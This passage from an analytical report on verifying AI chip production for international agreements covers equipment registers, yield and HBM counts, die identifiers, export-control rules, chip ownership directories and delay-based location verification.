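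The committee's April 2026 report quotes a bipartisan letter about US officials' visits to check equipment after delivery. These visits require Chinese permission and can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the officials. An owner with that much warning could move a machine, or at least change what it was printing.

Companies can also build new fabs faster than governments list them. The report cites news that Huali Microelectronics was preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai. The fab was not on the Entity List, and nobody had publicly identified its suppliers. The committee fears that the fab will already have its equipment by the time the allies agree to restrict it.

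Both reports argue for tighter controls and are openly hostile to China's government. However, the sales figures came from the toolmakers, and the complaint about visits is consistent with export enforcement elsewhere in this field. An agreement would have to make short-notice access a right, because an audit on the present terms could confirm little more than that a machine had once left the factory.

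### Machines made in China

Suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States can report only their own sales. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market grew from less than 10% in 2021 to more than 25% in 2026. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*, a Vietnamese news report, gives Bernstein's forecast for 2028 as 52%. If that forecast is right, foreign sales records will omit about half of China's new equipment by value by 2028.

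Lithography is the exception, at least for now. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun producing immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compared those five a year with ASML's 130. Analysts at JP Morgan doubted that the Chinese machines were ready for high-volume production, which requires speed, accuracy and reliability over thousands of wafers.

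Five unproven machines might matter to an auditor even if they matter little to ASML's shareholders. At a tenth of the example's rate, the five would together expose about 1,600 wafers a month, enough for the 29,000 chips in two months. A toolmaker may also disclose very little. Aishengna, for example, was founded in August 2023, has no website and has published nothing about its operations, though its corporate records name its shareholders and give an address.

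The EUV project in Shenzhen was much more secretive. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that Chinese scientists had completed a prototype EUV scanner in early 2025. The account rests mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said that former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had built the machine and that it filled nearly an entire factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

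ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. The Chinese team in Shenzhen has the advantage of knowing the technology works and having people who built it. Its main weakness is optics. ASML buys its mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, which takes months to make them, and the Chinese team has struggled to find anything comparable. The light source also needs more work. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a 15-watt source that another Chinese company, Langdao Silex, showed in 2026. Its parts are 90% domestic, and the company expects to need three to five more years to commercialise it. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to Soha.

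An audit that relied on foreign suppliers would have no record of the complete Shenzhen machine, though it might have found some of the parts. Reuters reports that the team salvaged components from older ASML scanners, bought others on second-hand markets, and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Intermediary companies sometimes concealed the buyer. A register would therefore have to track used machines through every resale, and record when one is dismantled and where its main components go. Baker proposes that inspectors watch machines being scrapped, as well as chips.

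Parts tracking will become less useful as Chinese firms learn to make the parts. Suppliers' records are probably a sound basis for auditing EUV machines until about the end of the decade. The records for immersion DUV machines already have a small but growing gap, and the only real remedy is for China's toolmakers to declare their machines on the same terms as ASML. Baker suggests that inspectors might continuously monitor what leaves the factories of the most centralised suppliers. That would be feasible at Aishengna while it makes five or 20 machines a year, if China agreed.

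### Could a state run a secret fab?

Scher and Thiergart think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret, and that international rules with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect an attempt. Much of the evidence supports them. A shortage of any one kind of machine can stop a fab's production, so a secret buyer would have to deceive many suppliers and keep deceiving them to get parts. Satellite images can show the construction. Huawei tried to obscure its links to a network of fabs, but Patel and colleagues identified several of the fabs, with satellite pictures of the sites. They estimated that the network spent $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

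A secret fab would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its AI chips. In April 2026 the House committee reported that the memory maker CXMT was not yet mass-producing HBM. Without imported or stockpiled HBM, a Chinese fab could have made working dies but still been unable to finish many AI chips. This obstacle may not last, but it gives auditors a second chance to detect the fab.

However, an equipment register could miss a small, secret fab. A fab competing with TSMC must produce tens of thousands of wafers a month, but one supplying a single secret training run needs to produce only a few thousand in total. It could be inefficient and use machines already in the country before the register began. It also wouldn't have to stay secret forever. The Shenzhen team kept its prototype out of the press for most of a year after finishing it, even though Western governments and companies were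 watching Chinese lithography closely. Whether intelligence agencies knew earlier is not public.

Baker's nuclear cases suggest that inspectors working alone could miss secret facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Tips from national intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for three of the four investigations, and the IAEA's own routine procedures prompted none of them. Chipmaking also has no obvious equivalent to the particles that secret uranium enrichment scatters, which inspectors can detect from some distance. However, Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium, which helps auditors.

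A state seems unlikely to build a large new fab without anyone noticing. An undeclared production line inside a known fab seems much more plausible, because the site already needs power, chemicals, engineers and deliveries for its declared work. Baker would adapt the data-centre inspections to this case, with inspectors looking for undeclared machines instead of undeclared chips. A state could also operate the fab openly and lie only about which chips it makes, in which case auditors would have to rely on telemetry and wafer inspections.

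The other weak point is the first inventory. If a state left ten scanners out when the register opened, later records of sales and imports would not include them. To guard against this, auditors could ask each manufacturer for the serial number of every machine it had ever shipped to the country, then require the state to show each machine or prove that it had been scrapped or exported. In China, they would have to account for a few hundred ASML immersion scanners, few enough to visit one by one.

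### Changes to equipment controls in 2026

The main proposal of the year was the MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House and Senate on 2 April. CNAS (2026), a think tank that supports the act, says it would prohibit the sale and servicing of critical chipmaking tools to advanced fabs in China. According to the office of Senator Ricketts, who is one of the act's sponsors, the restrictions extend to all subsidiaries and affiliates of the companies it names, including Huawei, SMIC and the memory chipmaker YMTC (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). This would make it harder to evade the rules by setting up a new company next door.

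The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) also requires officials to send congressional committees a list of the equipment and facilities it covers. That would be a first step towards an official register of fabs, though the United States would compile it without China's cooperation. US officials would also have to press allies to adopt China-wide controls on the equipment and to refuse licences for exports to the listed fabs and for servicing equipment there.

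The Dutch government has rejected the bill as an intrusion on its sovereignty. As of early December 2026, it was not law, and Congress was about to decide whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

A ban on servicing would be a powerful sanction. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese fabs would decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. Patel and colleagues expected a complete cut-off of American technology to badly handicap existing fabs or put them out of action within six months. But a servicing ban would also end the visits that now give outsiders their most regular view of the machines. A lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times predicts that Aishengna would take over the work, hire ASML's local staff, and take the scanners apart to learn from them. Auditors would then lose the service records, and China would get better at building scanners that no foreign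 company has on record.

An agreement could use the same dependence differently, by allowing the maker to service only registered machines. Owners would then have a reason to declare their scanners, and engineers would confirm a machine's serial number and location on each visit. This would work only while Chinese fabs still preferred the maker's engineers to their own.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty on AI, would require monitoring of chip production and key inputs such as EUV scanners. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking machines would not. The stated reason is that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many. A particular concern was that a country might join, build its own chip supply chain with imported machines, and then withdraw.

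## Counting chips at the factory

The number of scanners in a fab limits how many wafers it can pattern, but auditors need to know how many AI chips those wafers become. Outsiders can estimate how many dies fit on a wafer. The share of dies that work and the share of packages that survive assembly are harder to learn, because manufacturers guard both figures and both change as a process matures.

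### From wafers to working dies

A standard approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Advanced fabs use wafers 300 mm across. For a die of 800 mm², about the size of the one in an H100, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6, or 64 whole dies. The true number is slightly lower because the dies are spaced apart to leave room for the saw.

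Some of the 64 will have defects. The simplest model of yield assumes that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die:

yield = e^(−A × D)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre. An 800 mm² die covers 8 cm², so at 0.1 defects per cm² the average die has 0.8 defects, and 45% of dies have none. At 0.2 defects per cm², only 20% have none.

Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month. That makes 640,000 dies of 800 mm², or 6.4 million dies of 100 mm², a typical size for a phone processor. The number that work depends on the defect rate:

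| Defects per cm² | Working 800 mm² dies a month | Working 100 mm² dies a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 429,000 | 6.1 million |
| 0.1 | 288,000 | 5.8 million |
| 0.2 | 129,000 | 5.2 million |
| 0.3 | 58,000 | 4.7 million |

 

When the defect rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the fab loses about 10% of its small dies and 55% of its large ones. Because AI chips use large dies, yield is a much bigger source of uncertainty for them than for most other products.

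An auditor who knew only the number of wafers could misjudge the number of AI chips by more than a factor of two. A fab with 0.1 defects per cm² could report 0.2 and hide nearly 160,000 working dies a month. At two dies per package, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C, these would make up to 79,000 chips, more than twice the 29,000 needed for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations. Even if the auditor accepted a much closer estimate of 0.11, the fab could hide about 22,000 dies a month, enough for those 29,000 chips in less than three months.

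The yield formula also predicts too few defect-free dies, because real defects tend to cluster. A common correction for clustering (a negative binomial model with a clustering parameter of 3) raises the two totals for large dies from 288,000 to about 315,000 and from 129,000 to about 178,000. Auditors and a fab could disagree for a long time about which model fits.

Defective dies also complicate the count, because many of them still partly work. Designers of large chips include spare processing units and switch off the faulty ones. Nvidia, for example, sells the H100 with 132 of the die's 144 processing units turned on. If a fab with 0.2 defects per cm² could sell half of its defective dies in reduced form, its output would rise from 129,000 a month to about 385,000. A register should therefore include every die that can still do useful arithmetic, whatever grade the manufacturer gives it.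 A state seeking chips for a secret project might also accept dies that no commercial customer would buy.

### Checks inside the fab

Auditors with access to the fab could count working dies from its test logs, without a yield model. The fab tests every die before cutting the wafer and logs each result with the die's position. The count would be reliable provided that the logs are complete and have not been falsified.

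*Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes on-site inspections to determine how many chips a fab makes and of what kind. Besides counting scanners, inspectors could estimate the fab's maximum output from its floor area and take samples of chips, including unfinished ones. They could also stay at the fab permanently, as inspectors did at certain missile facilities under START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. In similar inspections, chemical weapons inspectors tour a plant, inspect it according to an agreed plan and then review its records.

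Such an inspection would rely on comparing records that different people and machines produce. The number of blank wafers bought should equal the total finished, scrapped, in stock or still in process. The number of exposures in the scanner logs should match the number of wafers and the number of layers on each. The testers should have run for about as long as it takes to test the reported number of dies. To falsify the output, a manager would have to change all of these records consistently.

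Meters and cameras could reveal some of what the records leave out. Meters on electricity, purified water and process gases would give only a rough idea of production, since consumption varies with the product, but they might reveal an entire undeclared production line. Cameras at the exits and in the scrap area could show wafers leaving by an unexpected route. Neither would detect a fab under-reporting its yield by a few per cent.

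Scrap checks are better suited to that problem. A fab that patterned 640,000 dies and reported 129,000 as working should be able to produce 511,000 failed dies. If it had secretly removed nearly 160,000 working dies and logged them as failures, about 31% of the reported failures would be missing. Inspectors could pick positions at random from the failure log and ask to see those dies. Ten picks would give them a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. Smaller diversions require more picks. If a fab with 0.1 defects per cm² removed 5,000 dies a month and logged them as failures, inspectors would need about 210 picks for a 95% chance of finding one missing.

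This check works only if the fab keeps its rejected dies until the inspectors have seen them. Inspectors would also have to retest some of the rejects, in case the fab had labelled good dies as bad to keep them for later. They would then have to watch all the rejects being destroyed. The fab could try to replace a missing die with a broken one from another wafer, so inspectors need a way to identify each die.

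### An identifier in every die

Many chips already contain an electronic chip ID, or ECID, which Cankaya describes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. An industry standard has defined the ECID since 2013. The ID usually encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates on the wafer. The fab writes it during wafer testing by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon, before the die is packaged or shipped.

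An inspector can read the ECID through test pins on the circuit board with a standard adapter, without opening the package. Changing it is much harder. Somebody with electrical access could corrupt the number by blowing more fuses, but could not choose a new number freely because blown fuses cannot be restored electrically. Writing a chosen number would take a focused ion beam, which works only on bare silicon. The attacker would have to strip the package off each chip, rewire the fuses and repackage it, and a laboratory could look for signs of the repackaging. This might be possible for a few chips but seems impractical for 29,000.

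The coordinates would help with the scrap check. If the fab gave every die an identifier, including those that failed, each wafer in the example would have 64 entries, each matching a working die or a piece of scrap. A missing die would leave a gap at a known position. A broken die from another wafer would show the wrong coordinates, unless it was too damaged to read.

Cankaya proposes that TSMC protect its list of identifiers with a cryptographic fingerprint. TSMC would use a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string that changes completely if the data change at all. It would hash each record, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single string remained. It would publish only that string, and a new one each time it added a batch of chips. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Public logs of website security certificates already use it, and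 have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates.

The published string would reveal nothing about TSMC's customers or volumes, and Cankaya expects the cost to be practically nothing. If an inspector later found a chip and wanted to check it, TSMC could show them the chip's record and the hashes on the path from that record to the published string. In a list of 20 million chips, the path has about 25 steps. If hashing the record with these hashes produced the published string, the inspector would know that the record already existed when TSMC published the string and that nobody had changed it since.

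Cankaya worries that an employee working with smugglers might delete the records of diverted chips, or that a government might later pressure TSMC to alter its past records. Both are plausible. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its 2-nanometre process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images. A string published before any dispute would also be more credible to both the United States and China than a list TSMC produced during one.

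However, the string would not prove that the list was complete, because TSMC could have left some chips out from the start. Cankaya regards this threat as somewhat contrived, because somebody would have had to arrange the secret production before governments had much reason to want it. That argument is fair for chips already made but weaker for chips made after an agreement begins, when cheating would have an obvious purpose. Auditors would then need the fab inspections to check the list as it grew. They might also discover an omission later, since a genuine TSMC chip missing from the list would be strong evidence of unrecorded production.

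The string also wouldn't reveal how many chips TSMC had made, because it looks the same for ten records as for ten million. To count the chips, auditors would have to see the records themselves, and Cankaya suggests showing them to inspectors with security clearance if necessary. The records also wouldn't show where a chip went after it left the factory. For that, Cankaya points to work by Zhang and Guin (2019), in which each company that handles a chip signs the chip's identifier before passing it on.

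The proposal also assumes that TSMC has kept the records. Cankaya infers this from the industry standard and from a fab's need for such data to trace manufacturing faults. The inference is plausible, but he cites no confirmation from TSMC. SMIC would also have to make the same commitment, or its dies would be missing from the list.

### Memory and packaging as separate counts

Because every AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, auditors can estimate output a second time from deliveries of memory, and a third time from the records of packaging plants. A factory cannot finish more chips than its scarcest input allows:

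finished chips ≤ packaging yield × min(dies / dies per chip, HBM stacks / stacks per chip)

The packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. The number of packages the plant can assemble sets a further limit.

China's production shows how much difference it can make to count HBM as well as dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC used all of them for 800 mm² dies with 0.2 defects per cm², it would make about nine million working dies a year. The report estimated that Huawei could build more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM, but about 300,000 at most with the HBM it was expected to have. An auditor who counted only dies could have overestimated the number of finished chips more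 than sixteenfold.

The size of China's HBM supply is itself disputed. According to an estimate in The Substrate, about 7 million stacks are enough for about 590,000 Ascend 910Cs at a packaging yield of 70%. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so exactly 7 million would fill 875,000 packages, and about 610,000 of those would work. The estimate is therefore consistent with a supply of slightly under 7 million stacks.

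SemiAnalysis's figure is lower because it assumes much less memory. Patel and colleagues expected foreign memory stocks to run out by the end of 2025, leaving Huawei with only what CXMT could produce. They put that at about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. The lower end is 2 million divided by eight stacks per chip, with no allowance for failed packages. At a 70% packaging yield, 2 million stacks would make only 175,000 chips, so the two estimates would differ by more if both assumed that yield.

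CXMT was not mass-producing the stacks as of April 2026, so even 2 million looks optimistic for that year. But Huawei's target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026 would be enough for 800,000 910Cs, which would need 6.4 million stacks. Huawei may have expected to find the memory, or planned to store the dies until it could. Outsiders have to argue from forecasts, but an auditor with the records of CXMT and the foreign suppliers could probably settle much of this disagreement.

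Auditors can prove less about a single year with the formula because dies and memory can be stored. If Huawei made 1.6 million dies and had only 2 million HBM stacks, it would use 500,000 dies and have 1.1 million left to make into chips once it got more memory. By Patel and colleagues' count, China had obtained 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Auditors would have to add each year's unused dies and memory to the next year's supply.

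Companies can also ship HBM inside another product. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. Patel and colleagues believe the scheme stopped after they exposed it. A register would have listed those stacks as parts of finished chips. To catch a scheme like this, auditors would have to test whether finished chips worked and track what happened to rejected packages, since someone might be able to salvage the memory from those too.

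A chip can also work without HBM. Patel and colleagues mention slower types of memory as an alternative but consider them unsuitable for leading language models that rely on reinforcement learning, or for serving models on a large scale. A project that accepted much worse performance might still use them, so auditors should count large logic dies even when there is no matching HBM.

The three counts are most convincing when different parties keep them. For an Nvidia chip, TSMC in Taiwan has the records of the die and usually of the packaging, while SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States have those of the memory. Someone who wanted to hide 50,000 chips would need several companies under different governments to falsify their records. Huawei aims to bring logic, memory and packaging under its own control, according to Patel and colleagues, and China's independent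 memory and packaging firms answer to the same government as Huawei. The three counts would still catch careless errors there, and perhaps a dishonest manager, but the state could coordinate false entries across all three. Independent checks on Chinese production would therefore have to come from inspectors at the factories.

Memory will not remain such a tight limit either. In September 2025, CXMT could already make about 250,000 wafers of ordinary memory a month. Patel and colleagues thought that with the right tools it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year using less than half of its capacity. Once it does, counting HBM will still help check other records but will no longer set such a low ceiling on China's output.

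### Dies that reached Huawei through an intermediary

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after US sanctions. Four years later, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. Li reports in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* that TSMC notified the US Department of Commerce and said it had acted promptly after receiving a suspicious order for something resembling the processor.

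The department began investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Two people familiar with the case said that a die TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B, and that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (The Japan Times, 2025). *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) gives the same account from the same two people, so it does not independently confirm the story. Both companies deny that TSMC supplied Huawei through Sophgo, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

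Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million of these dies, which it could use in either the 910B or the 910C. The fab in the example, making 288,000 working dies a month, would need ten months to produce that many. They would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, or about a million after packaging losses of 30%. A 910C is roughly comparable to an H100, so this one leak may have given China more computing power than all its smuggled AI chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

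The dies were also central to Huawei's business. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, mostly 910Cs. Each 910B contains one die and each 910C contains two, so those shipments required roughly two million dies. TSMC's dies alone could have covered them if packaging losses were low.

A perfect count at the factory would not have prevented this. TSMC presumably knew how many dies it had made and delivered, but it apparently did not know what they were for or who would end up with them. An audit would have the same weakness if it accepted a customer's word that a die was not for an AI chip. Auditors should instead assume that any large, advanced logic die is part of an AI chip until someone shows otherwise, and follow it at least as far as the packaging plant.

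Identifiers would have helped the investigation. TechInsights could tell from the silicon that TSMC had made the die, but an ECID, if the die had one, would also have given the lot and wafer, which TSMC could have matched to a customer's order immediately. Somebody would still have needed an Ascend chip to examine, and the first public teardown came after Huawei had already obtained large numbers of dies. TechInsights (2025) had analysed the newer 910C by August 2025. If auditors regularly bought and opened chips, they could discover a leak sooner.

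Patel and colleagues believe that the problem has continued, with Huawei using shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and data-centre processors. They have less evidence for this than the teardown provided for the 910B. If they are right, TSMC's screening was still failing in 2025. An audit limited to AI chips would not cover these parts, even though making them at TSMC frees SMIC's capacity for more AI chips.

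### The licensing rules for foundries and packagers

The US government has responded by making foundries check who designs their customers' chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, explains why in its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but the agency found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and then have another company package it into something much more powerful.

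Foundries often have no way to find out how fast a chip will be. Their contracts may forbid them to analyse a customer's design files, and the agency noted that speed can be difficult to judge even with the files. The agency therefore moved to two measures that are easier to verify, process generation and transistor count. The foundry already knows which generation of its process it is using, and it can work with the packaging company to establish the finished product's transistor count. Auditors would face the same difficulty in judging speed and could use the same two measures.

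Under the 2025 rule, a foundry or packager must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption if the designer is on an approved list or is "authorized", or if a trusted manufacturer attests that the packaged chip has few enough transistors. The approved list began with 33 companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other trusted countries, have no Chinese parent, and give the foundry information to pass on to the government. The agency initially approved 24 packaging and testing companies to attest to transistor counts, including TSMC, ASE and Amkor.

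The November 2026 rule removes much of that alternative. If the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, in another country on the US lists of concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, the foundry can generally no longer rely on such an attestation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The designer itself must be approved or authorized. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as closing one of three routes by which Chinese companies obtained computing power, namely designing a chip and having a foreign foundry make it. (The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.)

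Foundries and packagers also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this affects allies too. Israeli designers, for example, cannot become authorized, so those without approved status face immediate disruption. The authorized category was meant to be temporary. Designers would have had to apply for approval to keep that status from April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed the deadline to 31 December.

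If these rules had been in force when Sophgo placed its orders, TSMC would have needed a licence, because Sophgo is based in China. The rules would be less reliable against a company in a trusted country that concealed its Chinese owner. The foundry must look for the ultimate parent and, for authorized designers, fill in a form about warning signs, such as a customer who seems to be overpaying or a freight company named as the final destination. But these checks still rely on documents, many of which the customer supplies.

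The rules also create a small part of the record that an audit would need. Every quarter, foundries must report their sales of restricted chips to authorized designers, listing the designer's name, the product and the quantity. The agency put this duty on foundries because few can make such chips. However, the rules exempt approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, whose chips make up most of the world's AI computing power. The reports therefore cover less familiar customers, who may be more likely to divert chips, but leave out most of the computing power. An international audit would have to extend the reports to every designer and get an equivalent from SMIC.

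## Following chips from factory to data centre

Auditors can use a factory count to learn how many AI chips exist and could use a directory of chip owners to learn who holds each one, but no government keeps such a directory. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Auditors would need to know where every chip ended up.

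### What the directory would record

A chip would enter the directory as a die that had passed its tests, under the identifier that the fab writes into the silicon, with the fab as its first holder. The packaging plant would then confirm that it had received the die and add the finished chip's serial number. The server maker would record which chips it had mounted in which server, so that later buyers of an eight-chip server could check one serial number instead of eight. Inspectors would still have to open some servers, since somebody could have swapped the chips. The server might pass through a distributor before it reached a data-centre operator, who would enter the building's address.

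The seller and the buyer would both have to confirm each transfer. If only the seller had to confirm, a distributor could report a sale to a company that did not exist, leaving nobody responsible for the chips. The seller would remain the holder until the buyer confirmed delivery. The companies could sign each entry cryptographically, as in the scheme by Zhang and Guin that Cankaya recommends, so that neither could deny it later.

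Every holder's books would have to balance:

chips received = chips passed on + chips in stock + chips confirmed destroyed + chips missing

Suppose a server maker receives 50,000 chips in a quarter and ships 46,000 of them in servers. It can show an inspector 3,400 in its warehouse and has certificates for 100 that were faulty and destroyed. The remaining 500 are missing, and the auditors know which 500 because the directory lists each chip by its identifier.

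Entries would also change after installation. An owner that moved chips between its own buildings would report the new address, and one that sold them would need the buyer's confirmation. A chip that failed under warranty would usually go back to its maker, and the owner would get a replacement with a different identifier, so two entries would change. A scrapped chip would stay on the owner's account until an inspector had watched it being destroyed, as Baker proposes.

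If owners did not have to show auditors their dead chips, they could hide working ones by reporting them as failed. If 2% of chips fail each year, an owner of 100,000 would have about 2,000 real failures. By reporting 5%, that owner could hide 3,000 working chips. Ten such owners acting together could gather 30,000 in a year, slightly more than the 29,000 needed for a 100-day frontier run. Auditors might notice the unusually high failure rates, but insisting on seeing the dead chips would be simpler.

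### Who answers for a missing chip

The last recorded holder of a missing chip would have to explain the loss or pay a penalty. If one owner had many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, Shavit would have the inspectors or an international consortium investigate whether the owner was lying. The penalty would have to be higher than the price smugglers pay for a chip, or a dishonest holder could sell chips to them and still profit after paying it.

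A penalty also works only if the company still exists when auditors find the violation. Erich Grunewald of IAPS describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell companies then disappear. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time, which would cost $340 million at the H100's launch price.

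One remedy would be to keep the seller partly liable until the chips had been switched on and checked at their declared address. Server makers and large distributors have assets and reputations to lose, so they would have reason to vet unfamiliar customers more carefully. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends that exporters use automated searches of corporate filings to find concealed owners. These searches can stop a bad sale, but Avellar notes that they can't monitor a buyer afterwards.

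Liability would mean little if the holder's own government had ordered the diversion. The directory would still show how many chips were missing and where they were last recorded, and other governments could decide how to respond.

### Measuring distance by delay

The directory contains the address the owner declared, and location verification is a way to test that address remotely. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes delay-based methods as the most promising. Miller and Feldgoise's autumn 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, summarised in El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), covers the same method under the name ping-based location verification. Satellite positioning is less suitable, according to Transformer, because the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

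Auditors set up a server, called a landmark, at a place they have confirmed themselves. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with a private key stored in its hardware and sends back. The landmark then checks the signature against the chip's public key to confirm that the reply came from that particular chip. Because the number is fresh and random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.

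The landmark also measures how long the reply took. Since the signal had to travel there and back, the chip can be no further away than:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A landmark server across the strait in Singapore sends the chip a request and receives a signed reply 6 milliseconds later. Light in ordinary optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the 6 milliseconds cover the trip both ways, so the chip is within 200 × 6 / 2 = 600 km of Singapore. Hainan Island, in southern China, is about 1,950 km away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther still.

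Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious auditor would therefore use the higher speed, which gives a larger circle:

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance, ordinary fibre | Greatest distance, speed of light in vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 6 milliseconds | 600 km | 900 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
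| 60 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 9,000 km |

 

A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the auditor knows only that the chip is within 6,000 to 9,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes Johor and practically all of China. The chip might be in Beijing, or it might be in Johor, with the reply slowed by a congested network, an indirect cable route or deliberate delay by the operator. A chip can therefore seem further away than it is, but nobody can make it seem nearer without its key. A device close to the landmark could relay messages, but it would have to wait for the real chip's signature. Auditors would repeat the measurement, keep the fastest reply, and visit sites that never produced a fast one.

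The time a chip takes to sign also enlarges the circle. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, the delay measured at the landmark shows only that a chip in the next room is within 400 km, even if signals travel no faster than in ordinary fibre. Auditors could subtract the signing time only if they were sure that no chip could sign faster.

A landmark near a border needs a quicker reply to show that a chip has not crossed it. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds at fibre speed, or 0.9 at the speed of light in a vacuum. Several landmarks would help, because each reply limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, and the chip must lie inside all of the circles. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates a worldwide system would take 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.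 The upper figure is about the launch price of 370 H100s.

Measuring network delay is much better suited to export controls than to an international agreement. An export official wants to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China. An auditor under an agreement would also want to know whether a chip in China had moved from its declared data centre to an undeclared one 50 km away, which would add only half a millisecond to the delay. A landmark inside the data centre would narrow the area where the chip could be, but probably not enough to identify the building.

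### Chips that do not reply

The method works only when a chip has power and a network connection. Avellar warns that it offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before anyone installs the chips. According to Transformer, investigators have found that smuggled chips typically disappear in transit, on established trade routes.

The directory could partly make up for this with a deadline. If every chip had to reply from its declared site within, say, 60 days of leaving the server maker, a stolen shipment would appear as a block of identifiers that had never replied. Auditors would learn of the theft up to two months late, but probably sooner than from a court case or a newspaper.

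Missing replies from chips already in use are harder to interpret. On any day, some chips will be spares, under repair or switched off to save power, and owners of secret or sensitive systems may keep theirs off outside networks. A diverted chip would also fail to reply, because a genuine answer might reveal its new location. Suppose 3% of chips normally fail to reply in a given month. If an owner with 100,000 chips moved 29,000 to a secret site, the share would jump to about 32%, which would be hard to explain. If a government took the same number from a million chips belonging to many owners, the share would rise to only about 6%. That should still prompt questions, but the cause could be innocent, such as a large data centre moving to a new building.

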